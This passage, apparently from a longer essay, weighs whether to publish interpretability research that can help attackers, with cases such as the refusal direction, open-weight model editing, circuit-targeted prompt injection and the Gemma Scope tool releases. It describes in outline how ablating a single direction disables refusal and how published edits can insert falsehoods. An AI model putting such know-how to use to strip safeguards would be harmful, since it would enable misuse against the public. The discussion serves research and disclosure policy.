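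These arguments compare safety research with capabilities research, so they need to be reconsidered with an attacker as the opponent. The argument about trial and error holds up best. An attacker can send many prompts and see which ones work without knowing why, but a developer can't rule out hidden behaviour by testing any finite number of prompts. Knowledge of a model's internals should therefore be worth more to the developer. But current tools may not give developers that knowledge. In the *AuditBench* comparison, agents looking for hidden behaviour did best with tools that didn't use the model's internals.

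The argument about acting immediately fails for refusal. Once researchers had found the refusal direction, disabling refusal took a single edit, while defenders had to invent ways to make that edit harder. Part of the reason is that researchers confirm what causes a behaviour by ablation, which means removing the suspected cause and checking whether the behaviour stops. When the behaviour is a safeguard, that experiment is already an attack. Testing a backdoor this way does not create the same problem.

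Hobbhahn concedes that the defenders' advantage varies. He thinks it may be almost zero when researchers understand one specific phenomenon very well, and clearer when they develop general methods. He also expects it to disappear when researchers understand a system well enough to improve it but not why it improved. Attackers can benefit from a similar kind of partial understanding. According to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), a forum preview of the paper by Arditi and colleagues, the team first looked for the whole refusal circuit, but found only its rough outlines and learned little from them. They then found the single direction that mediates refusal, although they still did not fully understand how a model computes it from harmful text or turns it into a refusal. Finding the direction was enough to disable refusal, but a lasting repair may require understanding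 more of these steps.

For risky results, Hobbhahn suggests sharing them with a select group or keeping the research private by default.

### The 2026 survey and misuse

Barez and colleagues discuss attackers directly and call interpretability techniques "inherently dual-use". Knowledge editing, which changes particular facts stored in a model's weights, and steering can do harm as easily as good: editing can correct an error or insert a falsehood, and steering can suppress harmful behaviour or bring it out. An attacker with access to a model and a published account of its refusal circuit could write requests that do not activate the circuit.

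The survey classifies misuse as a current risk, and gives the example of attackers who use published editing methods to put false information into deployed models. This requires changing the weights, which outsiders normally can't do to a closed model. A more realistic attacker would edit an open-weight model and persuade other people to use the altered copy.

An attack that needs only text would threaten more models. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a workshop of the US National Science Foundation, raises the possibility that an attacker who knew which circuits become active could target a prompt injection more precisely. It adds that the same understanding may help defenders, and that analysing a system's weaknesses in this way still takes "very expert humans". The need for experts limits both attackers and defenders, but it may not last, since AI agents can already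 do some of this work.

Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers weigh the possible harm before publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, and withhold them "when warranted". If an analysis explains how a deployed model fails, researchers should work with its developer to fix the problem before publishing. Developers should combine several independent kinds of safeguard and may test them against adversaries who know exactly how they work. A system that passes this test does not depend on keeping the research secret.

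But they reject restrictions on interpretability research itself. They argue that openness lets other people check results, repeat experiments and find failures that might otherwise stay hidden, and that advances in understanding complex systems have often strengthened both attack and defence. The historical argument is a weak reply to critics, because both sides can become stronger without gaining equally. The argument from scrutiny is better, because after Arditi and colleagues published, other researchers corrected the idea of a single refusal direction, and some of their findings led to new defences.

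The recommendation to withhold some analyses is harder to apply because the survey does not explain how to decide which ones to withhold. A researcher would have to estimate who could use the finding, what they could already do without it, and whether anyone could fix the model in time.

### Who can see the model and who can repair it

With a closed model, only the developer can inspect the internals. The developer can also change the model or put a filter in front of it, and everyone who uses the service then gets the fix. Researchers told OpenAI about the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT before making it public, and the company patched the original version of the attack.

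Outsiders can still study an open-weight model and try the resulting attack text on the closed one, but such attacks transfer unreliably. Having the weights helps the developer only if it looks for a weakness and finds it. If someone steals the weights, the developer loses its exclusive access to the model's internals, though it can still repair its own service.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, attackers and outside defenders can inspect the same internals. The developer may still know more, because it has the training data and could study the model before release. But it can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so an attacker can keep an old version and try new methods on it for years. The developer therefore has to anticipate those methods before release, rather than respond to attacks as they appear, as it could with a closed model.

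Suppose a developer needs 90 days to repair a weakness that attackers would take 300 days to discover without help. If the model is closed and researchers publish on the day they tell the developer, attackers have 90 days to use the finding. If the researchers wait until the repair is done, attackers have none. With an open-weight model, the downloaded copies stay vulnerable, so publishing immediately lets attackers use the weakness 300 days earlier than they otherwise could. Waiting 90 days reduces this to 210. Telling the developer first therefore solves most of the problem for a closed model but only postpones it for an open one.

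The calculation leaves out the benefits of publication, which for open models come mainly in later releases. A developer who knows that one edit can remove a model's refusals might filter dangerous material from the next model's training data, add defences, or decide not to release the weights. Publication therefore makes existing models easier to misuse but may make future ones safer. Whether publishing is worthwhile depends heavily on whether developers use the information.

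### For and against publishing

Hobbhahn and Chan wrote about capabilities, but several of their arguments for publishing apply equally to defence against attackers. Many people need to work on the problem, and newcomers can't build on documents that circulate only among friends. Researchers explain their findings better and check them more carefully when they know others will read them, and publishing also gets them feedback. These benefits matter most for defenders outside the large companies, who would be the first to lose access if the work became private.

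Their main argument for caution is that publication is almost impossible to reverse. Even if every copy of a paper disappeared, someone might remember the method and rebuild it. They also argue that a few findings account for most of the effects, good and bad, so a researcher who has published five minor results without causing harm should not conclude that a major one will be harmless too. Most published circuits and features would be of little use to an attacker, but that is weak evidence that the next paper on a safeguard will be safe.

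Hobbhahn and Chan therefore propose differential publishing, in which the audience depends on the risk. A researcher might send a private document to a few trusted people, post on a specialist forum, release a preprint or submit to a conference. Hobbhahn and Chan recommend starting with a small group if the work could greatly advance capabilities, and publishing widely if it could not. The same approach could work for attacks on closed models, where the small group would include the company that can fix the model.

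McKernon and Shovelain compare this restricted sharing with keeping smallpox samples in secure laboratories, though they admit the analogy is imperfect. It fits some interpretability results better than others. A company can keep a feature dictionary for its own closed model, because outsiders can't train one without the weights. Nobody could have contained the refusal direction for long, because finding it only requires subtracting one average from another. The preview by Arditi and colleagues describes earlier work that came close to the same result. In 2023, one group had extracted harmfulness directions from a chat model and made it refuse slightly more often by adding one. Another had steered a model's multiple-choice answers towards and away from refusal, but could not get past refusals in free-form replies. Withholding the 2024 result would probably have delayed others without stopping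 them.

Hobbhahn and Chan also asked other researchers what they thought. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on extreme risks from AI, would ideally like a large interpretability community whose members share findings freely with each other but not with outsiders. A finding would stay private only until a member leaked it or an outsider discovered it. This arrangement would also exclude many of the people who check results or defend open models.

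Stephen Casper, who led the study of planted triggers in image classifiers, thought that if work is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it. Neel Nanda agreed that choosing what to study matters more than deciding what to publish, and he opposed secrecy because the field still had much to learn. Choosing safer topics avoids the need to keep results secret, but it assumes that researchers can recognise a dangerous result in advance, and Nanda soon supervised a project whose effects he did not foresee.

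### The decision to publish the refusal direction

That project was the work on the refusal direction. In the preview, Arditi and colleagues argued that publishing it created no new risk, because people already knew how to remove safety training cheaply with further training. All the models they studied also had publicly available base versions without safety training. They wanted to show how fragile current safety training was, inform decisions about releasing more powerful models, and encourage better safeguards.

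The point about base models is weaker than it looks, because a base model is not trained to follow instructions and so is harder to use than a chat model without refusals. The point about further training was correct, but the fact that people could do it is little evidence of how many would.

In a later comment on the preview, Nanda explained that he had thought publication was clearly fine, since anyone who really wanted a jailbroken model could train one. With open weights, only one person would need to do so, and everyone else could use the result. He now writes, "I was wrong on that one", because there was real demand for the method. He guesses that it spread because it was easier and cheaper than further training and other people wrote good software and tutorials for it.

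Nanda has not concluded that publishing was a mistake. He thinks jailbroken open models would have been available anyway, and that the paper's influence on research matters more than its influence on misuse. The paper inspired at least some research at all the leading laboratories, and later papers developed defences against its method. He had also hoped it would make people more aware of how fragile the safeguards on open models are. He thinks it probably did, but doesn't know whether this changed anything.

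His reassessment weakens a common argument for publishing attacks. A new method can add risk even when another already exists, because the existing one may need more skill, money or patience. It would be better to estimate how many more people could carry out the attack with the new method, and how much sooner they could use it on each new model. For example, the start-up that sells a version of GLM-5.3 without refusals released it in the same month as the original. Further training might have produced a similar product, but perhaps not as quickly or cheaply.

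Nanda also says he had not expected the paper to be a big deal, because he thought researchers already knew that most concepts correspond to single directions. The paper is a good example of Hobbhahn and Chan's warning that a few findings have most of the impact. Experts may not be able to tell in advance which findings those will be.

### Releasing tools for open models

Laboratories have also published trained tools. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a set of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of its open-weight Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. To produce it, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. The company believed it was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory.

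Some of the tools are for the chat versions of the models, and the announcement lists jailbreaks and refusal mechanisms among the things people can study with them. One of its illustrations is a feature for online scams and fraudulent emails. Google DeepMind hopes researchers will use the tools to audit AI agents and develop protection against jailbreaks, but the announcement does not discuss how an attacker might use them. *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*, Google's announcement of the first Gemma Scope, says the company considers "open access, transparency, and collaboration" essential for safe AI.

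The release probably helps attackers less than its size suggests. Anyone can already download Gemma 3, and finding a refusal direction takes only two sets of prompts, with no feature dictionary. Autoencoders are most useful for finding things nobody was looking for, which auditors need to do more often than an attacker who already knows which safeguard to remove. Few outside auditors could afford to train these tools themselves. Still, attackers could also use them to look for unknown weaknesses, and the company can't withdraw either the tools or the models.

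Anthropic made a similar choice when it released trained natural language autoencoders for open models. For its own closed models, it publishes findings but not the weights that outsiders would need to repeat the work.

The same question arises for models that help protect other software. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) analyses the circuits of language models that detect security flaws in code. The paper acknowledges that this knowledge could help people evade such a detector, but argues that the benefits of transparency outweigh that risk where users need to understand a tool's failures before relying on it. It recommends using the findings in adversarial tests and monitoring the detector continuously. This advice is reasonable for a company that can keep updating its detector, but it helps less once people are running copies the company can't change.

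### What a conference asks

Conferences can influence these decisions because many researchers want to publish there. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, uses a checklist to ask whether a paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. It suggests usage rules, access restrictions or safety filters. It recognises that effective safeguards are difficult to provide, but asks authors to make their best effort.

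*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) gives a typical answer for the field. It reports no safeguards because the research produced no new language models or text collections and its data about attention heads are unlikely to be misused. That is reasonable for a study of attention heads, but a paper on how to disable refusal could also truthfully report that it released no new model or dataset. A trained autoencoder is a model, so a question about safeguards could cover it. A refusal direction is only a list of several thousand numbers, and restricting access to it would achieve little if the paper explained how to calculate it.
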